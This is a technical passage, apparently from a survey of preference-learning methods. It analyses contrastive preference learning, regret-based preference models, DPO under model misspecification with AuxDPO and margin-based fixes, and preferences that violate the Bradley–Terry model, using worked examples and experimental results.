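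| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO plus supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is probably real. The comparison favours PEPO in one respect. The guarantees of the other two methods require the compared responses to come from a known distribution, but those in UltraFeedback came from many different models. In a test with three actions where the reference policy did match the data, χ²PO also outperformed DPO. When the researchers changed the reference policy to put almost all its probability on a poor action, χ²PO failed, but PEPO still found the best action.

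## Contrastive preference learning over sequences of actions

DPO and IPO treat each response as a single choice. A robot arm makes hundreds of choices in a row, and people who judge it usually compare short segments of its behaviour, which may begin in different places. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced CPL, a method whose loss trains a policy directly on these comparisons. With unlimited data, CPL recovers the best policy if people judge segments by how close they come to optimal behaviour.

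### Regret instead of summed rewards

Earlier methods assumed that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Hejna and colleagues challenge this assumption with a task where only reaching a goal earns a reward. Two segments that stop short of the goal both have a sum of zero, so the assumption implies that people would be indifferent between them, even if one moves towards the goal and the other moves away.

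In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people compare regret. Let V*(s) be the highest expected reward from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) the highest after first taking action a. The regret of a segment is

Σ_t (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t))

Each term in a segment's regret is the expected return lost by taking an action instead of the best one. The negative of this term is the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). The probability of preferring one segment to another is the sigmoid of the other segment's regret minus its own.

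Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, which is 5 steps away. A segment of two steps towards the goal and a segment of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. The first segment has a regret of 0. The second leaves the agent 7 steps away, so the trip takes 9 steps instead of 5, and the regret is 4. The regret model predicts that people choose the first segment 98% of the time.

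Comparing summed rewards can also fail to identify the best policy. If the reward for each step were 1 instead of −1, the best policy would avoid the goal for ever, yet people who compare sums over segments of equal length would make the same choices. Adding a constant to every step's reward can change which policy is best when the policy affects how long the task lasts. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the return of every whole trajectory is harmless.

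The two models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. A gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability is better on average than a safe 0, but one that wins 9 or loses 10 is worse. Someone who always prefers the larger sum ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so her preferences don't show whether gambling is right. Under the regret model, she prefers even a lost gamble to the safe option when gambling is the right decision. Such preferences are more informative, but people may well judge outcomes instead of decisions. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

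In a test of the models on people, 50 participants learned a delivery game and gave 1,812 preferences. The regret model had a log loss of 0.57 on held-out preferences, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. This result favours the regret model, but it does not settle the question about gambles because the game involved no chance events.

### From advantages to a loss

CPL relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the objective includes a bonus for randomness. The policy maximises the expected value of Σ_t γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) − α log π(a_t|s_t)), where γ discounts later steps and α sets the size of the bonus. In any one state, the best policy therefore maximises

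Σ_a π(a|s) (Q*(s, a) − α log π(a|s))

The calculation that gave DPO's target policy now gives π*(a|s) = e^(Q*(s, a)/α)/Z(s), and the maximum is V*(s) = α log Z(s). Taking logarithms and rearranging,

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

With α = 1, a policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has advantages of about (−0.51, −1.20, −2.30).

Write S_π(ξ) = Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) for the discounted log-probability of the actions in a segment ξ. Substituting the identity into the regret model and applying log loss gives CPL:

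L(π) = −E[ log σ(α S_π(ξ_w) − α S_π(ξ_l)) ]

where ξ_w is the preferred segment and ξ_l the other. Training needs no reward model or value function. *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* uses contrastive preference learning for this reason, because value functions learned from sparse rewards can be too optimistic about situations with little data. Replacing π with π/π_ref gives a version with a reference policy, which *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on. For single actions from the same state, that version is DPO.

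With the randomness bonus, an action can have regret without being a mistake. If a state offers ten equally good actions, each has probability 0.1 and an advantage of −2.30α. A forced action, the only one available in its state, has an advantage of 0. With α = 1, CPL's model therefore predicts that people prefer the forced action at odds of 10 to 1, even though both have zero ordinary regret.

### Recovery with unlimited comparisons

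The recovery theorem of Hejna and colleagues needs these assumptions:

- People's choices follow the regret model with the maximum-entropy advantages, and the developer knows α and γ.
- The data contain unlimited comparisons of every pair of possible segments.
- The learner can represent π*, and training reaches the global minimum.
- The preference probabilities identify the policy.

The last assumption follows from the others. As with DPO, the excess loss is an average KL divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities, so the minimiser predicts them all correctly. The difference S_π(ξ) − S_π*(ξ) must then be the same for every segment. If two segments differ only in their last action, equating their differences shows that log π(a|s) − log π*(a|s) is the same for both last actions. In any state where a segment can end, π is therefore a constant multiple of π*, and the constant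 is 1 because both policies' probabilities sum to 1. The last action then contributes nothing to the difference, whichever state it occurs in, so the same argument works for the second-to-last action, and so on back to the first.

The published proof instead sums over all possible last actions. With discounting, the probabilities in that sum are raised to the power γ^t and no longer add up to 1, so the step is valid only for γ = 1. The theorem itself holds for any positive γ, by the argument above.

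Hejna and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues for identifiability, but Knox and colleagues proved only that any reward function that fits unlimited regret-based preferences has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward function. Only optimal segments have zero regret, so the top-ranked segments reveal which actions are optimal, even if people never make random errors. This result does not determine the action probabilities of a stochastic policy, which the normalisation step does.

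Hejna and colleagues also describe identifiability as the loss being able to reach zero. But when preferences are noisy, the log loss stays above zero even for the true policy. In their proof, they rewrite the loss as a KL divergence, which is the excess loss and can reach zero. Zero excess loss does not guarantee identifiability either, as the earlier cases with an uncompared third action showed.

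The CPL paper also shows that CPL always learns the optimal policy for some reward function, however little data it has. This tells us little about CPL, because every policy π, including that of an untrained network, is optimal for the reward α log π.

### The comparison matrix

With finite data, we can write the loss as a logistic regression. Let ℓ be a vector that lists log π(a|s) for every state–action pair. Each comparison becomes a row of a matrix X, with γ^t in the column of the pair that the winner used at step t, −γ^t for the loser's pairs, and zeros elsewhere. The loss is then

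−Σ_i log σ(α (Xℓ)_i)

If Xu = 0 for some vector u, replacing ℓ with ℓ + u leaves every prediction, and therefore the loss, unchanged. However, ℓ + u may not describe a policy, because its probabilities may not add up to 1.

For example, suppose a robot chooses action 1 or 2 in state A and then, whatever it chose, action 1 or 2 in state B. The target policy is (0.75, 0.25) in A and (0.67, 0.33) in B, so the odds of action 1 are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. People compare only the segment "1, 1" with "2, 2". With α = γ = 1, the first wins at odds of 3 × 2 = 6 to 1. If the columns are A1, A2, B1 and B2, each win for the first segment adds the row

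(1, −1, 1, −1)

and each loss adds its negative. Both send u = (−ln 3, 0, ln 3, 0) to zero. Adding u to ℓ changes the entries for A to (0.25, 0.25) and those for B to (2, 0.33), neither of which adds up to 1. Rescaling gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0.86, 0.14). This doesn't affect the prediction, because rescaling adds the same number to both entries for a state and the row subtracts one from the other. The new policy also predicts 6 to 1. The data determine the product of the two odds but not how much each decision contributed.

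Comparing "1, 2" with "2, 1" fixes this. The true odds are 3/2 = 1.5, and the new row is (1, −1, −1, 1). The odds in A and B now have a product of 6 and a ratio of 1.5, so they must be 3 and 2.

A rank test covers the general case. It adds one row to X for each state, with π(a|s) in that state's columns and zeros elsewhere. A small change to ℓ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1 only if its product with each of these rows is zero. If the enlarged matrix has as many independent rows as columns, no small change to the policy leaves all the predictions the same. In the example, the enlarged matrix has four columns, and it has three independent rows with one kind of comparison and four with two kinds.

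Hejna and colleagues consider only the rank of X, which is too strict because with both comparisons X has rank 2 and the policy is still unique. Their general construction of many minimisers avoids this difficulty by assuming that each affected state has an action that never appears in the data. That action's probability can change to keep the total at 1.

Passing the rank test rules out only nearby alternatives. Suppose two actions both leave the robot in the same state, and the target policy gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. People compare "action 1, then action 2" with a segment of two forced moves. The odds of preferring the first segment are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to 1, and a policy of (0.2, 0.8) gives the same odds. Both policies pass the test, but the policy halfway between them has an excess loss of 0.013. The problem is therefore not convex, although Hejna and colleagues state that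 it is. The loss is convex in the log-probabilities ℓ, but the values of ℓ whose probabilities add up to exactly 1 form a curved surface, which is not a convex set.

One dataset in the paper's experiments had 20,000 segments of 64 steps, or up to 1.28 million state–action pairs, but only 10,000 comparisons. Another compared all 3.1 million pairs of 2,500 segments. The matrix with one row for each of these comparisons still has a rank of at most 2,499, because every row is the difference between the vectors for two of the 2,500 segments. A neural network has less freedom than these counts suggest because it shares parameters between states.

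### What the regulariser selects

To choose among the minimisers, Hejna and colleagues multiply the losing segment's term by a number λ between 0 and 1. The quantity inside the sigmoid becomes

α (S_π(ξ_w) − S_π(ξ_l)) + α (1 − λ) S_π(ξ_l)

The first part is the same for all policies that make the same predictions. The second part is larger when the policy gives more probability to the losing segment's actions. So between policies that fit equally well, the new loss is lower for the one that gives more probability to actions in the data.

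Suppose actions 1 and 2 are each preferred in half of their comparisons, and action 3 never appears in the data. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both have a CPL loss of 0.693. With the regulariser at λ = 0.5 and α = 1, their losses are 0.881 and 1.426, so the policy that gives action 3 zero probability now has the lower loss.

The regulariser also divides credit between decisions. When people compare only "1, 1" with "2, 2", the policy it favours among those that predict odds of 6 to 1 has odds of √6, about 2.4, in both states, whereas the true odds are 3 and 2. An even split is a reasonable guess, but it comes from the regulariser, not the data.

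The regulariser also moves the minimum of the loss when there is enough data. With unlimited comparisons of two actions and a target of (0.8, 0.2), setting λ = 0.5 and α = 1 puts the minimum where the first action has probability 0.83 rather than 0.8. The loss is therefore no longer proper for the outcome of the comparison, for the same reason that the Bounded DPO loss is not.

### The robot-arm experiments of 2023

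Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. They recorded mediocre policies, most of which succeeded about half the time, and labelled pairs of segments using regret estimates from a policy that always succeeded. One baseline cloned the preferred segments. Another, P-IQL, learned a reward from the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on it. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks.

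| Data | Cloning | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| State readings, all pairs of 2,500 segments | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| State readings, 10,000 pairs | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Images, all pairs of 2,500 segments | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Images, 10,000 pairs | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

CPL had the highest average on every dataset, though its lead over P-IQL almost disappeared on the last one. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter as many parameters. PPO averaged about 60% on state readings, even with 3.84 million extra steps of experience.

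CPL had mixed results with real human preferences on simulated walking tasks. It scored 109.1 against P-IQL's 88.6 on one dataset, but 48.3 against 71.6 on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single person who labelled the second dataset followed fixed rules instead of judging regret.

Success rates do not show whether CPL recovered π*, and the experiments departed from the theorem in several ways. They used λ = 0.5, and the MetaWorld policies were Gaussians with fixed variance centred on a single predicted action, which can represent few optimal policies. Several estimates of the advantage, including α log π, also disagreed when the researchers compared them, although they are equal in theory.

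### Labelling segments with the policy that produced them

CPL scores each action as if optimal behaviour followed it. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue that regret should depend on the policy π that actually produced the segment, so they replace Q* with Q^π, the expected value of taking an action and then following π. They prove that

Q^π(s, a) − V*(s) = α (log π*(a|s) − K(s, a))

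where K(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of KL(π, π*) over the later states that π visits. The reason is that using π instead of π* for one decision costs α KL(π, π*), just as it costs β KL(π, π*) in DPO's objective, and these costs add up over the later states.

Their method, PPL, puts this score into the loss. It estimates K from the next few steps of the segment, and with zero steps it reduces to CPL. It's unclear whether people judge segments this way, since someone watching a short clip can't see the policy behind it. The experiments don't test this, because the labels came from Hejna and colleagues' formula, which uses only the values of the optimal policy.

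On the original MetaWorld state data, PPL and CPL performed about equally. With all pairs of segments, PPL succeeded 65.0% of the time and a rerun of CPL 64.0%, averaged over the six tasks. With 10,000 pairs, the averages were 63.1% and 61.9%. Cho and colleagues then made new datasets, some from policies that succeed about 50% of the time and others from a mixture of those policies and weaker ones that succeed about 20% of the time.

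| New data | Cloning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% policies, all pairs | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| 50% policies, one comparison per segment | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixture, all pairs | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixture, one comparison per segment | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

CPL came last on all four, behind even cloning. Mixing policies cannot fully explain this, because CPL was already last without the weaker policies. The new data also included the part of each episode after the robot succeeded, which the original code removed, and the labels were probably noisier.

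When the policy that produced a segment is unknown, PPL can assume a deterministic one that always takes the recorded actions. This lowered performance only slightly on data from the 50% policies, but substantially on the mixture. Under this assumption, PPL's formula is the same as CPL's with twice the weight on every action after the first few. Much of PPL's advantage over CPL on the 50% data may therefore come from a larger α rather than from knowing the policy. The larger drop on the mixture is better evidence that knowing the policy helps.

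## DPO when the model cannot represent the target policy

The proof that DPO recovers the target policy assumes that the model can represent every policy. No language model can, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses and so cannot adjust the probability of each response separately. DPO may then learn a policy worse than the one it started from, even with unlimited data that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

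### The closest reward that the model can express

A restricted set of policies gives a restricted set of implicit rewards, which may not include the true reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO selects the available reward closest to the true one, which they describe as a weighted projection. The distance is the excess loss, which is still the KL divergence between true and predicted win probabilities, weighted by the number of comparisons of each pair.

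If the set contains the true reward (up to a constant), the distance is zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise the model can't fit every pair, and training will make it less accurate on rarely compared pairs so that it fits common ones better.

### A policy with one parameter

Their counterexample has three responses with rewards (2, 3, 1), so people like response 2 best, then response 1, then response 3. The model has a single parameter θ:

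π = (e^θ, e^−θ, 1) / (e^θ + e^−θ + 1)

The reference policy is uniform, with θ = 0. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. The target policy makes both more likely than response 3, which no value of θ can do.

The implicit rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0) plus a constant. With β = 1, the three comparisons favour different values of θ:

| Comparison | True difference in reward | Model's difference | θ that fits |
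|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | −1 | 2θ | −0.5 |
| 1 against 3 | 1 | θ | 1 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | −θ | −2 |

Only the comparison of responses 1 and 3 favours a positive θ. Let n₁₂ be the number of times people compare responses 1 and 2, and so on. To find the minimum of the loss, set its slope to zero:

2n₁₂[σ(2θ) − σ(−1)] + n₁₃[σ(θ) − σ(1)] + n₂₃[σ(θ) − σ(−2)] = 0

At θ = 0 the left-hand side is 0.462n₁₂ − 0.231n₁₃ + 0.381n₂₃, which is negative when n₁₃ is greater than 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃. The loss then falls as θ rises from zero and, because it is convex in θ, has its minimum at a positive θ. If people compare each of the other two pairs five times, 19 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 are enough for this to happen.

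Gopalan and colleagues use counts of 5, 5 and 50, with exact preference probabilities. The solution is θ = 0.40, which gives the policy (0.47, 0.21, 0.32). The probability of the best response drops from 0.33 to 0.21, the second-best response becomes the most likely, and the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.90. If people compared only responses 1 and 3, θ would rise to 1 and the expected reward would fall to 1.85.

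The loss depends on β and θ only through their product, so for any β the minimum is at θ = 0.40/β. The published proof uses an approximation that is accurate for large β, but that approximation is not necessary here.

This failure depends on how often each pair is compared, not on a lack of data or poor coverage. The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, and people compare every pair. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives θ = −0.43 and the expected reward rises to 2.17. Sampling responses independently from the uniform reference policy would produce equal counts, so the failure requires responses sampled from another distribution, such as the mixture of models behind UltraFeedback.

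### What a separate reward model changes

In two-stage training, a reward model with a free score for each response learns the rewards (2, 3, 1) from either set of counts. Reinforcement learning then maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty over θ. For β = 1, the best θ is about −1.0, which gives the policy (0.09, 0.66, 0.25) and an expected reward of 2.42. The unrestricted target is (0.24, 0.67, 0.09), so the second stage also misses it, but the policy it finds is the best available under the developer's own objective.

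With an accurate reward model and exact optimisation, two-stage training cannot reduce the expected reward below that of the reference policy. Training can always return the reference policy, which has no KL penalty, so any policy that beats it on the objective must have a higher expected reward.

Hu, He and Wipf prove in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that DPO and two-stage training can have different minimisers under any kind of constraint on the policy, including constraints from the architecture, weight decay or early stopping. Their proof considers prompts with two responses each, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. Under these assumptions, two-stage training with the true reward minimises KL(π, π*), while DPO minimises KL(π*, π). As in distillation, the direction of the KL divergence matters only if the model cannot reach the target.

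For example, suppose the target policy picks the first response 99% of the time for one prompt and 50% of the time for another, but the model has to use the same probability for both. DPO sets that probability to the average, 0.745. Two-stage training sets it to 0.91, because its divergence heavily penalises putting probability on a response that the target almost never picks.

Hu and colleagues also tested this on a problem with three responses. They added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives and measured the distance between the learned policies. The distance was negligible without the penalty and grew considerably as the penalty increased. However, the same penalty has more effect on a flatter loss, and the DPO loss is very flat at the β of 0.1 that they used, so part of the distance may come from the scale of the losses.

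The advantage of two-stage training depends on the reward model. If the reward model in the counterexample could express only rewards of the form (θ, −θ, 0), it would learn the same wrong reward as DPO, and the second stage would produce the same policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse every combination, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation:

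| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model can represent the target | Both methods reach the target | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy model cannot | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can be better |

They argue that the policy usually has the harder task. A reward model only has to score complete responses, whereas a policy chooses one token at a time. At each point, the target policy weights the next token by e^(q/β), where

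q = β log E[e^(r/β)]

and the average is over the ways the reference policy might continue after that token. To judge a solution to a mathematics problem, a reward model may only need to check the answer. The first word of the target policy's response already depends on how likely each opening is to lead to a correct answer. This may be why developers can often use a fairly small reward model. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system that used 6 billion parameters for the reward model and 175 billion for the policy.

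Experiments on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) tested the predictions with safety preferences. When the first half of the policy's layers was frozen, two-stage training beat a version of DPO that collects new comparisons as the policy changes. When the reward model was weakened instead, DPO did better. The first test was as favourable as possible to two-stage training, because its reward model was the same network that generated the preferences.

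### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a way to get the benefit of a flexible reward model without a second stage. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response. The loss then compares

β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + δ(y)

for the two responses. With unrestricted offsets, the model could fit the preferences perfectly without changing the policy at all. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that satisfy

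Σ_y π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. The left-hand side is the rate at which the expected value of δ changes as the policy moves away from the reference. If it is zero, then adding δ to the reward gives reinforcement learning no reason to move the parameters in a different direction, at least near the reference policy. The offsets can absorb the parts of the reward that the policy cannot act on, leaving θ to fit the rest.

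In the counterexample, the derivatives at θ = 0 are (1, −1, 0), so the condition requires δ₁ = δ₂ and leaves δ₃ free. The offsets of responses 1 and 2 then cancel, so comparing those two responses is enough to determine θ, giving 2θ = −1 and θ = −0.5. Offsets of (1.5, 1.5, 0) make the other two comparisons fit as well, so the loss reaches its lowest possible value and the relative counts no longer matter.

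The table shows the paper's results. The paper uses the equivalent rewards (1, 2, 0), which give the reference policy an expected reward of 1.

| Method | θ, counts 5, 5 and 50 | Expected reward | θ, equal counts | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.895 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.969 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.199 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

AuxDPO finds the right direction with both sets of counts, but −0.5 is half of the best value, −1.0. The theorem behind the method guarantees the best θ only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives −0.050 and the best value is −0.053. At β = 1, AuxDPO still achieves most of the possible gain. It raises the objective from 1 to 1.12, where the maximum is 1.15, while DPO lowers it to 0.84.

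Gopalan and colleagues also fine-tuned language models. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The first column of results is for the model trained on the general comparisons in UltraFeedback. The second is for the model trained on other MMLU-Pro questions, with the correct answer as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser.

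| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO also usually did best in a separate test of whether models gave the better response a higher probability. One exception was Llama-3.2-1B trained on UltraFeedback, where IPO improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 14.6% and AuxDPO improved it by 12.5%.

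It isn't clear that these gains come from fixing the projection. The condition on the offsets has many solutions when the sum runs over all possible responses, but the implementation checks it on one small batch at a time. With 8 billion parameters and a handful of responses, the derivatives are almost certainly linearly independent, so only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly. The implementation replaces the condition with a penalty and pushes the offsets away from zero. The nonzero offsets could help in other ways, such as by absorbing errors in the labels.

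### Consistency within a class of models

A developer might settle for a model that ranks responses correctly, even if it doesn't match the target policy. Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the standard losses do not guarantee even correct ranking for neural networks.

They consider a hypothesis class H, the set of scoring functions h that a model can represent. The ranking error of h is how often it gives the losing response the higher score. A loss is H-consistent if there is a non-decreasing, concave function Γ, with Γ(0) = 0, such that for every h in H

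excess ranking error of h ≤ Γ(excess loss of h)

Both excesses are relative to the best function in H. Each also includes a correction, which is zero if a single function in H does best on every pair.

Their negative result assumes that H can rank any given pair correctly and includes the function that scores everything zero, and that for some pairs no function in H can produce more than a tiny difference in score. They expect the last assumption to hold for near-synonyms. Under these assumptions, they prove that any Γ that works for every data distribution must be at least 1 everywhere, which makes the bound useless because no ranking error exceeds 1.

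Suppose, for example, that all the data concern one pair, that the second response always wins, and that no function in H can separate the scores by more than 0.01. With β = 1, the zero function has a log loss of 0.693 and the best function in H has a loss of at least 0.688, so the zero function is within 0.005 of the minimum. But if a tie counts as a preference for the first response, the zero function ranks the pair wrongly every time. A smaller maximum separation would make the excess loss even smaller.

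The theorem shows that no single level of excess loss is low enough to guarantee a small ranking error on every dataset. The last of the five conditions for recovery, that a small excess loss implies a small error, therefore fails. This result is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that minimising the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. In this example, the exact minimiser ranks the pair correctly.

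An exact minimiser can also rank responses wrongly, as DPO does in the one-parameter counterexample. No single θ is best for all three pairs, and H-consistency would not rule out the resulting error because its correction term allows for it.

### Adding a margin

The proposed repair requires a minimum difference γ between the scores of any two responses. A model that ranks a pair wrongly then does so by at least γ, which noticeably raises its loss. For DPO, Mohri and Zhong prove that the excess ranking error is at most the excess loss divided by βγ. If β = γ = 1 and the corrections are zero, an excess loss of 0.005 would limit the excess ranking error to 0.5%.

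A continuous model cannot meet this requirement if its preferences reverse from one prompt to another, because the difference in scores must pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin into the loss, replacing the score difference h(y_w) − h(y_l) with h(y_w) − h(y_l) − γ, so that a wrongly ranked pair always has a substantial loss. The resulting bound has an additional term to account for requiring the margin.

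That term can be large when people disagree. Suppose they prefer one of two responses 60% of the time, and β = γ = 1. Ranking the pair wrongly increases the error by 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6, but the additional term alone is 0.56, so the bound is too loose to exclude a wrong ranking. The margin also changes which policy minimises the loss. With a uniform reference policy and unlimited data, DPO would choose the preferred response 60% of the time. The version with a margin would choose it 68% of the time, so it ranks the responses correctly but doesn't recover the target policy.

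A fixed margin also forces models to separate responses that mean almost the same thing. Mohri and Zhong's method, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B ranked 79.0% of clearly different test pairs correctly with SA-DPO, compared with 76.6% for DPO and 78.0% for SimPO, an existing method with a fixed margin. On the fifth of pairs that were most alike, it ranked 70.0% correctly with SA-DPO, 59.0% with DPO and 65.0% with SimPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, an automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's 58.5% of the time.

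These results support the method more than the explanation for it. In a test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms, SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003, while DPO stalled at 0.170. But SA-DPO is meant to separate near-synonyms less than DPO does, and it separated them more, with a final score difference of about 6.3 compared with 1.7. Its margin is also close to zero on such pairs, which makes its loss almost the same as DPO's, so something else probably caused the difference in training.

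Mohri and Zhong also argue that a loss that grows faster for wrongly ranked pairs gives better guarantees when a model's score differences are bounded. They fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, with a margin of 1. The final ranking accuracy was 71.6% with log loss, 94.5% with squared error and 99.7% with a cubic loss. People often disagree in such judgements, so the model more likely reached 99.7% by memorising training pairs than by better learning what people prefer.

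### Very large models

The negative result of Mohri and Zhong has limited relevance to large models with unbounded scores, because it assumes that some score differences always stay tiny. A model that can rank a pair correctly and multiply all its scores by any constant can make the difference for that pair arbitrarily large. Mohri and Zhong also prove that consistency holds for a finite set of pairs if people's preferences never vary and the model can rank every pair correctly and scale its scores in this way. Bounded scores bring the problem back, and Mohri and Zhong suggest that fine-tuning only a small number of added parameters can have this effect.

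The projection result applies to models of any size, but model size affects how much harm the projection does. A large model can adjust many probabilities almost independently, so the true reward may be close to one it can express. Gopalan and colleagues trained different shares of the parameters in models with up to 8 billion. Accuracy generally rose with the share trained, with little gain above 75%. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when only the last layer or a few added parameters could change. This fits the theory, but AuxDPO also did better when all the parameters could change, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of limited capacity.

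Large models also have constraints that more parameters would not remove. Developers often train them for only one or two passes over the comparisons, partly to avoid the diverging log-ratios that DPO produces on finite data. Hu and colleagues' argument implies that stopping early is enough to make DPO give a different result from two-stage training, though no experiment here measures that difference in the largest current models. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that extra capacity also cannot help when no single set of scores fits people's preferences.

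## Preferences that no single score can represent

In the previous section, people's preferences fitted the Bradley–Terry model but the policy could not match them. Suppose instead that the trained model can represent every policy and data are unlimited, but the preferences violate Bradley–Terry. If the comparisons connect all the responses and no preference is certain, the DPO loss still has a unique minimiser. However, that minimiser depends on which pairs people compare, so it is unclear in what sense it could be the true policy.

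### Log odds around a triangle

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills and colleagues separate the properties of log loss from the restrictions that a policy adds. Consider a predictor that can take any two responses and return any number f(y, y′), which the sigmoid turns into a win probability. If p is the true probability that y beats y′, log loss has its minimum at

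f*(y, y′) = log(p/(1 − p))

An unrestricted predictor therefore recovers the log odds of every pair, whatever pattern the preferences form. A policy has less freedom, because in DPO each f is the difference between two implicit rewards. Around any three responses, such differences cancel:

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0

The left-hand side is the curl of f on that triangle. If the curl of f* is zero on every triangle, Bradley–Terry holds. We can show this by picking any response y₀ and giving each response y the score f*(y, y₀). Because the curl is zero on the triangle formed by y, y′ and y₀, f*(y, y′) is the score of y minus the score of y′.

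The triangle-curl I is the average squared curl of f* over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. It is zero exactly when preferences fit Bradley–Terry. For a model that can represent any score, Wills and colleagues prove that

lowest excess loss ≤ I/24

If all the true and predicted win probabilities also lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

lowest excess loss ≥ δ²I/6

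Here the excess is relative to the unrestricted predictor. Both bounds follow from the mean squared error of I/3 between f* and the closest set of score differences. The second derivative of log loss with respect to the log odds is at most 1/4, so this error adds at most one-eighth of I/3 to the loss. Under the extra condition, the second derivative is at least δ², which gives the lower bound. The proofs assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from one distribution and that no preference is certain. I depends only on the preferences and the sampling, so a larger network cannot reduce it.

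### A cycle and a consistent ranking

Suppose that response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 0.7. Each log odds is ln(7/3), or 0.847, so the curl, their sum around the cycle, is 2.54. If people compare the three pairs equally often, every response wins half of its comparisons. The DPO loss then has zero slope at the reference policy, and because the loss is convex, this is its minimum. DPO therefore returns the reference policy, as it would if people had chosen at random. The reference policy predicts 50% for every pair, which gives a log loss of 0.693. A predictor that didn't have to give each response a single score could reach 0.611.

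Three independent draws from three equally likely responses are all different 2/9 of the time. The curl is zero otherwise, so I is 1.44, and the bounds put the excess loss between 0.022 and 0.060. The actual excess loss is 0.055, because a third of the pairs drawn match a response with itself and have no excess loss, while the other pairs have an excess loss of 0.082.

Preferences can violate Bradley–Terry without any cycle. Someone who knows the right ranking but presses the wrong button 30% of the time would choose response 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 1 over 3, again each with probability 0.7. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two probabilities imply that response 1 beats response 3 at odds of (7/3)², a probability of 0.84. The log odds around the triangle add up to 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847 = 0.847, but Bradley–Terry requires them to add up to zero.

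With equal sampling, the minimiser predicts 0.64 for the two neighbouring pairs and 0.76 for response 1 against response 3. Its excess loss is only 0.008 on pairs of different responses. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the minimiser gives the three responses probabilities of 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17, in order.

### Preference accuracy

Wills and colleagues also measure how often a policy moves in the direction that people prefer. Contextual preference accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the winner has gained probability relative to the loser, compared with the reference policy. Unchanged ratios count as half. If P* is the highest accuracy that any predictor can reach, then

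P* − P(f) ≤ √(2 × excess loss of f)

Predicting q when the truth is p lowers accuracy by at most 2|p − q|, and |p − q| is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Accuracy therefore approaches its maximum if the excess loss approaches zero. This result is standard, and Wills and colleagues do not claim it as new.

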